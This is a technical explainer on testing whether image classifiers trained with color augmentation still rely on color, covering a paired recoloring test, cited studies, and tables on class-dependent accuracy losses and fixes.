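If a model is 90% accurate overall and 80% accurate at night, the ratio of its night error rate to its overall error rate is 2. If color training lowers overall accuracy to 80% and leaves night accuracy at 80%, the ratio falls to 1 even though the model has not improved at anything. Reports should therefore always give the accuracies next to the ratio.

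Accuracy is also worth breaking down by background color, because a model that has stopped using the object's color could still be using the color behind it. *Better May Not Be Fairer* (2023) had people sort the test images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by background color. Models with human-level overall accuracy still had uneven accuracy across these groups, even with ImageNet pretraining or data augmentation.

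Lighting must not correlate with class in the test photographs. If all the green bananas were photographed in cool morning light and all the yellow ones in warm afternoon light, a model could sort them by the overall tint of the picture. Photographing every class under every lighting condition avoids this.

### The paired recoloring test

The first three checks may miss a model that has replaced color with another cue, so a paired recoloring test changes color directly. Each test image is recolored twice, once in a way that leaves the correct label unchanged and once in a way that changes it. To pass, the model must keep its original prediction for the first version and change it for the second.

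1. Choose images in which color is the only cue to the class, such as close crops of a lit lamp.
2. Recolor each image in two ways, with changes of about the same size.
3. Have several people who know the classes label all the versions in random order, without seeing the original label.
4. Keep an image only if at least 70% of the people agree on each version, and their labels show that one change kept the class and the other altered it.
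5. Count a pass only if the model agrees with the people on the original and on both recolored versions.

The red lamp from the earlier example suits this test well because a shift of 40 degrees leaves it red in one direction and makes it amber in the other. Since the shifts are equally large, a model cannot pass by reacting to any big change and must respond only to the shift that turns the lamp amber.

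A model that ignores color holds every time and never switches, so its pass rate is zero, although its robust accuracy could be excellent. Reporting how often the model holds and how often it switches is still useful, because a model that changes its answer too easily can also have a low pass rate. With 100 images, a rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 points.

Recoloring an object can change its gray level as well as its hue. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) turned objects in 64 photographs red or blue and kept their HSV saturation and value the same. But pure red and pure blue have different gray levels, so a model without color vision could still detect the change. Some image pairs should therefore use colors with equal gray levels, like the pure red and dark green in the earlier example. If the model's answer changes between the two images in such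 a pair, it must be using color.

In the same experiment, each photograph contained two objects, and the researchers recolored one at a time and asked about both. The answer should change for the recolored object and stay the same for the other. A traffic-light detector could be tested the same way by recoloring one of two signals in a street scene.

A model might also react to visible traces of editing instead of to the color. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) used an image generator to change the color of animals in some pictures and to redraw others without changing the correct answer, so both kinds of picture have the same artificial look. In a recoloring test, the version that keeps its label can serve as this control if the same software makes both it and the version whose label changes.

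The new colors determine how hard the test is. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) describes a set of everyday objects recolored with colors drawn from the answers a vision-language model ranked least likely. Its developers avoided similar colors, such as red and orange. This makes the correct answer clear, but a model could pass and still confuse red with amber, or one stage of ripeness with the next. For color-defined classes, the test should include colors just beyond the label-changing distance.

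*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports experiments with 469 of these pictures, including a blue strawberry. The two questions were what color the object is in the picture and what color it usually is. Anyone testing a vision-language model should ask explicitly about the color in the picture, since "red" is a correct answer if the question is about strawberries in general. The study analyzed only the pictures for which the model had answered both questions as expected. That is sensible for studying how a model resolves the conflict between the two colors, but a check on color use has to count the failures too.

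### What to change when a check fails

The cropping experiments suggest that when yellow lights lose accuracy, exempting them from recoloring can make things worse. Balestriero and colleagues exempted the harmed classes from cropping, and those classes did not regain their accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that the problem often comes from the class that gains false positives. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car", so the model learns to label wheels as cars. They therefore used milder crops for the 50 classes whose false positives had grown most.

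| Cropping during training | All 1,000 classes | 50 harmed classes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% |
| Mild for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% |
| Strong, but none for harmed classes | 76.1% | 43.0% |
| Strong, but milder for classes with most new false positives | 76.7% | 56.3% |

The last method recovered nearly half of the gain that mild cropping gave the harmed classes, while barely lowering average accuracy. For the traffic lights, the equivalent is to narrow the bound for red, because the model confuses recolored red lamps with yellow ones. Nobody seems to have tested this for hue, but it fits the rule that the bounds of two classes must add up to less than the distance between the classes.

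Another approach keeps the augmentation unchanged and gives weak classes more weight in training. In *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation*, Jiang, Ban and Weng (2024) multiply each class's weight by $e^{-v}$ after every pass through the data, where $v$ is the class's training accuracy, and then rescale the weights to add up to 1. With each update, a class with 60% accuracy gains about 35% in weight relative to one with 90%. A lower limit keeps any class from losing nearly all its weight.

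The test used jitter of brightness, contrast and saturation, but not hue. The table shows the gap between the most and least accurate classes, averaged over eight jitter settings.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | With class weights |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 28.7 points | 24.3 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.1 points | 50.1 points |
| Fashion-MNIST | 48.7 points | 44.7 points |
| Mini-ImageNet | 58.2 points | 54.1 points |

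The gaps shrank by 4 to 7 points but remained large. Lost color information cannot explain all of them, since the clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST are grayscale. Jiang and colleagues point out that such gaps also occur without augmentation, and they report no run without jitter for comparison. Weighting also cannot restore information that a model no longer uses. If the model cannot distinguish red lamps from yellow ones, more weight on yellow will mostly turn missed yellow lights into missed red ones.

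The right change depends on which checks fail:

| Result of the checks | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Two color-defined classes are confused more often, and the model rarely switches | The bound is more than half the gap between them | Narrow the bound, or add recolored pairs with corrected labels |
| One class loses recall while a neighbor gains false positives | Recolored images of the neighbor look like the weaker class | Narrow the neighbor's bound first |
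| Recall is stable, but the model fails the paired test on close crops | Position or background has replaced color | Train on close crops and varied backgrounds |
| The model withstands hue shifts but fails under real lamps | Hue shifts imitate those lamps badly | Train on tints or on real photographs |
| The model switches correctly but often fails to hold | Training included too little harmless color variation | Widen the bound, but keep it below half the gap |
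| Lost accuracy returns when any reasonable label counts | The labels are ambiguous | Correct the labels before changing the training |
| Classes that do not need color lose as much as those that do | The loss comes from another part of the training | Test the pixel changes and other augmentations separately |
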